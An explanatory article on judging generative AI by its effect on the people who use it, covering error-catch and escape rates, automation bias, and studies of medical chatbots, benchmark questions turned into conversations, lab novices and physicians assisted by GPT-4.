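# Evaluating generative AI by its effect on people: benchmark scores, error detection and decision speed

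## Model scores, human ratings and human outcomes

Developers and buyers mostly compare generative AI models by benchmark score, which is the share of a fixed set of test items that a model answers acceptably with no user involved. But most people use a model to help with their own work, such as diagnosing a patient or writing a function. Evaluation by human outcomes measures whether the person's finished answer was right, how long it took, and whether the person noticed when the model was wrong.

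In a hypothetical case, a company wants to rent an office. The lease is forty pages long, but the director who must sign it wants to read only two, so the company's lawyer has a language model draft a two-page summary.

### Three kinds of evaluation

The model's developer could test it on this sort of work by collecting a hundred leases, asking experienced lawyers to list the points that a summary of each must contain, and counting the summaries that get those points right. The lawyers' list is the reference answer, which is the answer a study treats as correct when it scores results. HumanEval, a well-known benchmark for code, similarly has the model write short programs and checks whether each one passes a set of tests. Scoring against reference answers is easy to repeat and makes models easy to compare, but it measures only the output, because nobody in the test uses the summaries to make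 a decision.

The developer could instead show people two summaries of the same lease and ask which they prefer. Chatbot Arena ranks models from paired choices like these, and companies that sell coding assistants measure preference by counting how often programmers accept a suggestion. Ratings measure readers' impressions of an output, and readers sometimes confuse one quality of a text with another. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people judged answers from several language models over three rounds. They frequently confused correctness, relevance and consistency, and they relied more on surface cues as the tasks grew denser, so well-formed wrong answers passed as credible.

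Measuring human outcomes means giving the summary to the lawyer and examining what leaves her desk.

The phrase "human in the loop" is used both for collecting ratings and for measuring outcomes. The survey *Interactive Natural Language Processing* (2023) describes the key challenge in evaluating human-in-the-loop interaction as whether a model satisfies human preferences. *The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same phrase for programmers who solve tasks with a model's help. The human may be a rater, who scores the output without changing it; a reviewer, who checks and corrects a draft before anyone acts on it; or a user, who prompts the model and uses its output in their own task. Only reviewers and users produce finished work, so only studies of them can report the errors left in that work or the time it took. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction*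 (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) draws a similar distinction, using the term human evaluation, not interaction, when a person only reads and judges outputs and cannot prompt the model or change its text.

### One summary, from prompt to signature

The lawyer in the example is both the user and the reviewer. She uploads the lease and asks for a two-page summary of the rent, the notice period and the tenant's duties. If she forgets to upload the amendment that changed the rent, even a flawless summary of the pages she did upload will mislead the director.

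The model drafts the summary in a minute. Suppose it gives the notice period as three months when the lease says six, and omits a clause requiring the tenant to restore the office to its original state. If the lawyer checks the notice period against the lease, she catches and corrects the error. The missing clause is harder to catch because the summary has no sign of it, so she has to read the lease itself. She may also introduce an error by changing a service charge that the model had right. The summary then goes to the director, who signs the lease. Any remaining error has escaped review and may not be discovered until the company tries to move out.

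Suppose the lawyer and her colleagues do this 200 times, again with invented numbers. If 20 of the drafts contain an error that matters, and for simplicity only one each, the model's error rate, *q*, is 10%. The lawyers notice and correct 14 of the 20 errors, so their catch rate, *h*, is 70%. The other six summaries go out with their errors, so the escape rate, the share of finished pieces of work that still contain a model error after review, is *q* × (1 − *h*), or 3%. The lawyers also wrongly treat nine of the 180 sound drafts as faulty, a false alarm rate, *f*, of 5%. The catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a lawyer who rewrote every draft from the lease would catch nearly every error but would also treat every sound draft as faulty. Psychologists analyse this trade-off using signal detection theory.

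A benchmark can estimate *q* but not *h* or *f*, which depend on the person and the working conditions as well as on the model. In ordinary work, *h* is hard to measure because nobody knows how many errors went unnoticed. Researchers therefore often seed outputs with errors so that they know what there was to catch.

Decision time runs from receiving the task to handing over the final answer. If a lawyer spends three minutes on the prompt, one minute waiting, twenty checking the output and six fixing it, her decision time is thirty minutes, however quickly the model wrote. Checking time is the easiest to cut, but if she cuts it, she will probably catch a smaller share of the errors. In a study that reports only speed, inadequate checking can therefore look like efficiency.

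Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. If the lawyer says she is 90% sure of each of fifty summaries, she is well calibrated when forty-five are correct and overconfident when only thirty are. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice against the available evidence, or to miss what the machine did not flag. The lawyer would make an error of commission if she let "three months" stand with the lease open at the right page, and an error of omission if she never looked for the restoration clause because the summary omits it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition by Mosier and colleagues that makes this distinction and describes people using the machine's cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

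The firm still cannot tell from these figures whether the model was worth using. To find out, it needs to compare lease summaries produced in three ways: by the model alone, with its draft going straight to the director; by an unaided lawyer; and by a lawyer assisted by the model. Three wrong summaries in a hundred is an improvement if unaided lawyers get eight wrong, but a worse result if they get only one wrong.

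### Two lines of research

Psychologists and engineers in human factors research were studying people who supervise machines long before language models existed. Much of the field's work on automation bias comes from aviation and health care. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse of automation, meaning overreliance on it, from disuse. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See wanted designers to aim for appropriate reliance, in which people follow the machine when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

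*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed complacency, the poor monitoring of a machine, together with automation bias, which researchers had previously treated as a separate subject. It found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the machine for attention, as is common in a law office. Reliable machines seem to make it worse. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a machine's failures when it was less reliable, though even then fewer than people doing the task by hand. A better benchmark score may therefore not lower the escape rate. If the lease model improved until only 5% of its drafts were faulty, but the lawyers relaxed until they caught only 40% of the errors, the escape rate would still be 3%.

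*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* measures the effect in a simpler technology, the alerts in drug-prescribing software. Correct alerts cut participants' prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect alerts raised them by 86.6%. When the software failed to raise an alert it should have raised, participants missed 28.7% more errors than they did with no alerts at all, apparently because they took the lack of an alert to mean that the prescription was safe. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a medical article, argues that language models increase the danger because a fluent, coherent recommendation spares the reader the effort of forming an alternative, which makes uncritical acceptance more likely.

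The other line of research began among people who build and test language models. Lee and colleagues' framework, HALIE, records the whole exchange between person and model, including the user's opinion of it, as well as the quality of the final text. They tried it on five tasks with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 and one model from AI21 Labs. In one task, 342 crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions, half of them with a model's help and half without. TextBabbage, a small model, had the worst score on nutrition questions when working alone but tied for best as an assistant. Such reversals were in the minority, and each subject had only six questions. Across all subjects, people got 69% right with help from TextDavinci, a larger model, and 48% to 54% with the other three.

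Their summarisation task is the most similar to the lease example. Thirty-nine crowd workers corrected summaries that the models had written, and eighteen outside raters judged a sample of the uncorrected drafts. The raters found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the source document, but only 65% of TextDavinci's. Yet the crowd workers edited TextBabbage's drafts most and TextDavinci's least, and they rated TextDavinci the most helpful. This may be partly because TextBabbage copied long stretches of the source, which keeps a summary accurate but does not make it good. The workers may also have missed errors in TextDavinci's drafts, since the raters found that about a third of them contained something the document did not support. The number of edits alone cannot show whether this happened.

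In a 2024 study of programming, Mozannar and colleagues had 243 participants, four fifths of them computer science students, solve coding tasks for 35 minutes, either unaided or with one of seven models. The models had access to the task only if the participant typed it in. Unaided participants took 400 seconds per task on average. Those using GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, the only statistically significant reduction. Those using CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less, those using GPT-4o took 60 seconds less, and those using CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took 10 seconds more. No model significantly increased the number of tasks that participants completed.

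Programmers tended to work faster with models that had better benchmark scores, but the gains in speed were not proportional to the gains in score. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. With 25 to 35 people per model, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's autocomplete suggestions and 9% of CodeLlama-7b's, even though they spent less time per task with CodeLlama-34b, so a company choosing between the two by acceptance rate would have picked the one with slower users.

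All these models were superseded long ago, but the method of timing people as they do a task with a model has lasted. Later researchers, including an Oxford group that tested medical advice on members of the public, used it where the stakes were higher.

### The recent case for measuring human outcomes

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026) make the broadest version of this argument so far in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, a position paper with no measurements of its own. They review 28 cases that they describe as deployments, from education, health care, software engineering and law. They argue that in each case a system did well on a convenient measure and failed on what mattered in use.

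They trace the failures to three habits. In "proxy displacement", evaluators substitute a convenient measure for the real goal. For example, they count code as good because it passes its tests, though about 40% of completions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot contained a known type of security weakness. In "temporal collapse", evaluators mistake how well people perform while they have the model for lasting skill. In "distributional concealment", evaluators report an average that hides a group for whom the system fails.

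Mondal and Bhardwaj would measure utility instead, which they define as *U* = *C*<sub>after</sub> − *C*<sub>before</sub>. *C* is a list of indicators, such as decision quality and calibration, of what a particular person can achieve towards a particular goal in a particular setting. The "before" can be either the person's ability before she ever used the system or her unaided ability at the same time as the "after". Comparing the lawyer's assisted and unaided work today shows how much the model helps her, while comparing her unaided work today with her unaided work of two years ago shows whether she is losing the skill. To isolate what the model contributes, they prescribe comparing the human alone, the AI alone and the human with AI.

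The cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests. (The paper elsewhere gives that number as 25 and as 24.) Several do not involve generative AI, such as a hospital alert system that missed 67% of sepsis cases and a score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. One is an inference from the psychology of memory about what AI summaries "plausibly" do to students. Many of the cases that do involve generative AI document faulty outputs but not their effects on people. For example, a legal research tool from Westlaw gave false or unsupported answers to 33% of queries, which is a figure for *q*, but the case does not include how many of those answers lawyers caught. The collection is good evidence that benchmarks miss serious faults, but much weaker evidence that people work worse with the models than without them.

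Mondal and Bhardwaj agree with critics that human factors researchers have evaluated technology by its effect on people for decades, but reply that the people who build AI benchmarks have not adopted the practice. They are more concerned that following real users for months is slow. They suggest simulated users as a partial substitute, but concede that a simulator built from a language model may share the blind spots of the system being tested, so it would first need to be calibrated against data from real deployments.

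They would keep benchmarks, but for any system whose use has serious consequences they call benchmark performance "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of utility. The coding study supports "not sufficient", since a large gain on HumanEval led to little measurable gain in speed. TextBabbage's results on six nutrition questions suggest that "necessary" may be the weaker claim.

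## Why a high model score need not help the person using it

Suppose the law firm in the lease example replaces its model, which makes 20 errors in 200 drafts, with one that makes 10. The lawyers caught 60% of the old model's errors, but they relax and catch only 40% of the new one's. If they never introduce errors into a correct draft, the number of faulty summaries that go out falls from eight to six, and the escape rate, *q* × (1 − *h*), falls from 4% to 3%. Halving the model's errors has therefore reduced the errors that reach the director by only a quarter.

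The firm is still better off, and would remain so until the catch rate fell to 20%, when eight faulty summaries would go out again. The catch rate can fall less before the gain is lost if reviewers were more careful to begin with. If the lawyers had caught 90% of the old model's errors, letting two through, they would have to catch 80% of the new model's errors to match that. (When *q* halves, the break-even catch rate is 2*h* − 1.) The firm might have done better to keep the old model and improve the checking, since lawyers who caught 80% of its 20 errors would have let only four through.

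In practice, lawyers sometimes spoil sound drafts. If they spoil a share *s* of them, the share of wrong summaries becomes *q*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *q*)*s*. The better model produces 190 sound drafts, and spoiling two of them would bring the number of wrong summaries back to eight. The model's error rate can also be higher in use than on a benchmark, because a user may leave out information that a benchmark question would include, as when the lawyer forgets to upload the amendment.

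Patients are in a similar position because they often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between benchmarks, which start from a well-formulated problem, and consultations, where a doctor has to draw one out of the patient by taking a history. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the one they finally accepted.

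### A trial of chatbots for medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) shows where correct answers are lost when members of the public consult a model. In the Oxford group's experiment, three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), and revised them until they agreed on where the patient should seek care. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The two groups' judgements served as the reference answers.

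The 1,298 participants, all adults living in the UK, each read one or two scenarios as though the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. Three groups consulted a chatbot: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3, or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the website of the National Health Service (NHS). Everyone then chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named all the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

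The researchers also gave the scenarios and the same two questions directly to the models, and searched the participants' conversations for mentions of relevant conditions.

| Model | Model alone named a relevant condition | Conversation mentioned one | User named one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | under 34.5% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | under 34.5% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | under 34.5% |

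The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

Some of the loss occurred because participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario did not tell Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

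In another pair of conversations, two participants described the same haemorrhage to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second said that the headache had come on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of this kind of bleeding. GPT-4o told the second participant to seek emergency care. It told the first to lie down in a dark room, without asking whether the headache had come on suddenly. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in the model, and press reports repeated the point, although the two participants had given GPT-4o different information.

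The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model gave a correct answer first, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In one conversation, a model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number to somebody in Britain.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a later study of symptom assessment, attributes the fall in accuracy largely to incomplete or misrepresented information from non-experts. The figures in the table suggest this is only part of the explanation. The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by 18 to 32 percentage points from the model working alone to the model in conversation, and by at least another 31 to 39 points from the conversation to the user's answer. At most about half of the participants whose conversation mentioned a relevant condition went on to name one.

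The participants' mistakes were partly understandable, because the right condition usually came mixed with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. The participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

The scoring may also somewhat exaggerate the widely quoted drop from an average of 94.9% for the models alone to under 34.5% for participants. An answer counted as correct if any condition it listed was relevant, with no penalty for wrong ones, so a longer list was more likely to be marked correct. If the models listed more conditions than the participants did, that accounts for part of the difference.

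The gap between the models and their users was smaller for choosing a course of action than for naming conditions, but this choice matters more because it determines whether a patient reaches the right care. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, a much lower score than they achieved for naming conditions. Their users chose correctly in under 44.2% of cases, though the difference between model and users was not statistically significant for Llama 3. Chatbot users and the control group did about equally well, and both tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

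Asking participants for their opinions would not have revealed the problem. Those who used GPT-4o were worse than the control group at naming the condition, but more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human users would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, and compared each model's score with the accuracy of its users. Across three models, ten scenarios and two questions per scenario, the model's score was higher than its users' accuracy in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several, the model scored above 80% while user accuracy was below 20%.

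The exam results were largely uncorrelated with the users' results, so the exam did not show which scenarios would give users trouble. If it had, the difference in level would matter less. However, some of the question sets were very small, with six questions on tinnitus and ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage, so chance may have hidden a modest relationship.

A simulated patient seems a more promising test because it at least has a conversation with the model. The researchers had GPT-4o play the patient and told it to use simple language and not to invent symptoms. It discussed every scenario ten times with each of the three models, 300 conversations in all. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. Using simulated patients thus reproduced roughly half of the drop in how often a relevant condition was named.

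But the simulated patients struggled with different scenarios from the real participants. Bean and colleagues measured this with a linear regression for each model. A coefficient of 1 would mean that when simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than on another, real participants also did ten points better on average. If the coefficient were 0, the simulated results would be no help in predicting how people would do.

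| Model | Coefficient for course of action | Coefficient for relevant conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

All six intervals exclude 1, and only the interval for GPT-4o's course of action clearly excludes 0. The intervals are so wide because each estimate uses only ten scenarios. The simulated patients also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either all ten times or never.

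### Would newer models change the result?

Bean and colleagues concluded that none of the three models was ready for direct patient care and that developers should test such systems with real users before releasing them. Critics have raised several objections to different parts of that conclusion.

One limitation is that the participants were acting. Ethan Goh, who leads a network for evaluating medical AI at Stanford, made this point in a New York Times article reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). People may talk to a chatbot differently when the symptoms are their own. It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Real patients have more reason to take care, and they can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. But they may be frightened or in pain, and they don't have a clear written description of their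 symptoms to work from.

The control group had no chatbot but could use their usual sources, so the trial cannot show whether a chatbot is better than nothing. It does show that these chatbots were no better than what people would otherwise have used, which is the more useful comparison for a health service. The choice of control group does not affect the gap between how the models did alone and how people did using them. The scenarios may have favoured search because they described common conditions, and Bean and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for rare ones.

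The most serious objection is that the models are old. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, about sixteen months before publication. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had phased out the model in the study and that current ones were significantly better at answering health questions. Exam scores have risen. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, a Google Gemini model answered 97.4% of a set of US licensing questions correctly in a more recent study.

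However, more medical knowledge in the models could hardly have helped participants name a condition, since the 2024 models alone already did so in 94.9% of cases. It could have helped more with choosing a course of action, which the models alone got right only 56.3% of the time. Any other improvement would have to come from the conversation between user and model. The OpenAI spokesperson cited company data showing that current ChatGPT models are roughly six times more likely than the earlier version to ask a follow-up question. That should help when users forget to mention symptoms, but it would help less when they receive the right suggestion and don't adopt it.

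As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models and human participants. The Oxford group is planning one in other countries and languages, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax, *Study: AI Chatbots Regularly Give Wrong Health Advice* (2026). One of the study's co-authors, a GP, argues in Business Standard's *AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that tests of newer systems for triage (sorting patients by urgency) suggest the same problems remain.

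The available triage tests give conflicting results, and they mostly leave out the user. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined the consumer health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases, varied the circumstances of each and collected 960 responses. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke, but told patients with impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the prompt mentioned friends or relatives who played down the symptoms.

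By contrast, Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised all five emergencies she gave them, while the NHS's online symptom checker missed one. But she used only ten scenarios in total, so her test could easily have missed the kind of failure that appeared in the larger test.

Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026), in *CARE-Bench*, tested more directly whether models ask for the information they need. They reconstructed medical conversations turn by turn and had 11 models respond at each point. When the correct response was to ask for more information, models given a short instruction about the task asked only 33.5% of the time. They often recommended care before they had the necessary details. Newer models may ask more questions than GPT-4o did in 2024 but still ask too few.

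The study by Breda and colleagues avoids the objection about acting because its participants had real symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and were on average about 28% more accurate. The researchers judged accuracy by whether the chatbot's top five suggestions included the diagnosis participants reported receiving from a health professional.

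This is good evidence that a chatbot can make up for some of what users leave out. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list and did not examine which diagnosis the user believed or whether they sought the right care. In the Oxford experiment, users did not take up at least half of the chatbot's right suggestions.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults a chatbot to help them prepare for a medical appointment. Compared with users of a basic version, users of two specially designed versions more often said they felt prepared and confident about what to ask, and clinicians rated their conversations as more comprehensive. These measures similarly don't show whether the appointments went better.

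Bean and colleagues therefore provide strong evidence about the three models they tested, and strong evidence that exam scores are no substitute for testing with people. It is an open question whether people make better medical decisions with a current chatbot than with a search engine. That may also have become harder to answer, because AI summaries in search results were still limited in 2024, and a control group that searches the web today will probably read some.

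### Turning benchmark questions into conversations

One difficulty with the Oxford comparison is that exam questions and patient scenarios are different tasks. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, avoided this by giving people the benchmark questions themselves. They took 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, and recruited 650 online workers for their main study. Each worker answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b, and earned ten cents for each correct answer.

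Chang and colleagues first showed that part of the gap between a benchmark and actual use comes from the benchmark's question format. Many leaderboards require the model to reply with a single letter. Scores from this format differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 percentage points. When the researchers let the model answer in its own words, as it would in a chat, the average difference fell to 10 points.

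A difference of 10 points can still change which model a buyer should choose. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points on average when the models worked alone and answered freely. Among people who went straight to the chatbot, those with GPT-4o did 9 points better than those with Llama. Among people who had to attempt the question themselves first, the advantage was 5 points. A company that could run the smaller model cheaply on its own devices might reasonably accept a loss of that size. Mozannar and colleagues' coding study showed a similar pattern.

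The conversations show why the gap shrank. Only 34% went the way a benchmark assumes, with the user entering roughly the original question and submitting the model's answer. Users often asked a related but ambiguous question, for example leaving out a number needed to solve a maths problem.

Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations in which a user got a question wrong that GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In most of them, therefore, the model gave the user no correct answer to accept or reject. In the Oxford experiment, more of the loss in accuracy came after the model had mentioned the right condition. The multiple-choice format may explain some of this difference, since matching an answer to one of four options is easier than picking out one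 diagnosis from a long conversation.

Users also corrected the models. Among questions with enough answers to compare, users of Llama-3.1-8b did better than the model alone on 44% and worse on 39%. Users of GPT-4o did better than the model alone on only 15% and worse on 57%. A weaker model makes more mistakes that a person can correct, which helps explain why the difference between the models was so much smaller when people used them.

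Having a chatbot helped people more often than it harmed them. When people answered a question first by themselves and then with a chatbot, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates held for everyone, people who got less than about 84% of the questions right on their own would benefit on average. They probably don't hold for everyone, since people who are usually right may be better at spotting bad advice.

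Chang and colleagues also tested simulated users, with more encouraging results than Bean's. They had GPT-4o play the user and compared its accuracy on each question with that of real users. At first, the correlation between the two was 0.41 when the simulated user consulted GPT-4o and 0.39 when it consulted Llama. Both figures were lower than the correlation obtained when the model answered the question alone in its own words. The simulated user did much better than real users because it didn't make the mistakes people make.

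The researchers then trained the simulator on real conversations about 60% of the questions and tested it on the rest. The correlations rose to 0.63 and 0.65. For Llama, this was only slightly better than the 0.61 from testing the model alone. These results support Mondal and Bhardwaj's view that developers should calibrate simulated users against data from real ones, which still requires collecting human data first. A simulator trained on multiple-choice maths questions may also be poor at imitating how a frightened patient describes a headache.

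### From written answers to practical work

In all these studies the finished product was an answer. Benchmarks may be an even poorer guide when the user has to do something with their hands. Language models do very well on biology benchmarks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, whether the models would also help novices carry out a demanding series of laboratory tasks.

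The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone received training in using language models before they were assigned to a group, and nobody received guidance on the tasks from another person. The researchers preregistered completion of the core sequence of tasks as their main outcome.

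Four of the 77 participants with the models completed it (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without them (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could not measure the effect precisely. The confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's completion rate to more than two and a half times that rate. The result rules out a very large benefit from mid-2025 models on this outcome but is compatible with a moderate one.

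Other novices have benefited considerably. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised non-experts' accuracy on computer-based biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a study of 68 students, those with a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one.

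The type of work may explain some of the difference. A novice taking a test on a computer can submit what the model writes, whereas Hong's participants had to carry out the instructions at a laboratory bench. Unlike most of the Oxford participants, the medical students also had enough training to describe a case properly and recognise a plausible diagnosis. But the studies used different models and tasks of very different difficulty, so it is unclear from them how much each factor matters.

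## Comparing the assisted person with the person alone and the model alone

In the Oxford trial, people who consulted a chatbot did no better than people who used their normal sources, and they named far fewer relevant conditions than the chatbots did alone. These are separate findings. To learn whether a tool helps its users, researchers compare assisted people with unaided ones. To learn whether pairing the tool with a person adds anything, they have to compare the pair with whichever of the two does better alone. If *P* is the unaided person's score, *M* the model's score alone and *A* the assisted person's score, then:

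assistance gain = *A* − *P*

combination gain = *A* − max(*P*, *M*)

A positive combination gain is called complementarity. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) calls it synergy, and calls a positive assistance gain human augmentation. The combination gain is never larger than the assistance gain, because the better of *P* and *M* is at least as high as *P*. A study that reports only the assistance gain therefore tends to make the tool look better than it is.

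Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong in which one of the two gains was positive and the other negative. Participants used the same interface for every task and classified items with the help of a model that was right 73% of the time.

| Task | Unaided (*P*) | Model alone (*M*) | Assisted (*A*) | Assistance gain | Combination gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
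| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

The model helped people with both tasks, but on the hotel reviews the model alone was more accurate than the people it assisted. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model on it.

A person who reviews a model's drafts, as the lawyer does, raises the score by correcting errors and lowers it by spoiling sound drafts. The difference between the assisted score and the model's score is therefore *A* − *M* = *qh* − (1 − *q*)*s*, where *q* is the model's error rate, *h* is the share of errors the reviewer corrects and *s* is the share of sound drafts the reviewer spoils. The better the model, the fewer sound drafts a reviewer can spoil before review lowers the score. With an error rate of 10% and a catch rate of 70%, the lawyers could spoil almost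 8% of the sound drafts before they did worse than the model. If a new model got only 2% of drafts wrong and the lawyers caught half of those errors, they could spoil only about 1%.

### Two trials with physicians

The best-known early result comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), a trial published in JAMA Network Open. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 50 American physicians, 24 of whom were still in specialist training. They randomly assigned half to use GPT-4 alongside their usual references, and told the others not to use any language model. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes, which are written cases, based here on real patients. The cases had never been public, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

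For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses with the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group the answer came from. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Adjusted for differences between physicians and between cases, the assistance gain was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8).

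The researchers also gave the cases directly to GPT-4, using a prompt they had refined beforehand. Its median score over three runs was 92%, and it scored 16 points higher than the control group after adjustment (2 to 30). Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored well below GPT-4 alone.

The trial is small, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a critical review, warns against reading it as proof that GPT-4 makes no difference to physicians. The interval rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The estimate for GPT-4 alone is even less certain because it comes from three attempts at six cases.

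Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) described a companion trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, which Nature Medicine published in 2025 as *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. Management reasoning means deciding what to do for a patient, and it often has no single right answer. If a scan happens to reveal a two-centimetre lung nodule, an immediate biopsy may be best for a patient who is unlikely to come back, while repeated scans may be best for one with a short life expectancy. For each of five cases, a panel of five people, most of them outside experts, agreed on a list of all the reasonable answers. The lists were so thorough that a physician could score 40% without having done badly.

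This time assistance helped. The 46 physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and the 46 without it 35.7%, an adjusted assistance gain of 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2). The physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it, so the combination gain was roughly zero.

### Why the two trials differ

In the management trial, the assisted physicians gained 12.1 points on questions that asked for diagnostic decisions, compared with 6.1 points on the management questions. This is a reason to doubt that language models help with management but not with diagnosis.

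The scoring may matter more, because the management trial gave physicians credit for every reasonable answer and deducted nothing for wrong ones. GPT-4 tends to write longer answers than physicians do, so those who borrowed from it may have scored higher simply by writing more. Goh and colleagues raised this possibility in their preprint, and the published version's supplement includes analyses that adjust for answer length. The diagnostic trial didn't penalise wrong answers either, but it limited physicians to three diagnoses and three next steps, so they had less to gain from writing more.

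Goh and colleagues suggest that consulting GPT-4 may have worked as a "time out" in which physicians stopped to consider the patient's circumstances. If so, some of the benefit came from the two extra minutes they spent on each case. The trial did not test this, because it had no third group told to spend two more minutes on each case without a model.

Chance could also account for much of the contrast. The diagnostic trial was designed to detect a difference of 8 points, so it could easily have missed one of 6.5, and its confidence interval includes that value. The two trials used different scoring systems, but their scores were similarly spread out, so comparing them is not unreasonable. The trials differ more strikingly in how much of GPT-4's advantage the physicians gained. In diagnosis, GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the control group, while physicians with access to it scored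 2 points higher. In management, GPT-4 alone scored about 7 points higher, and physicians with access to it gained nearly all of that.

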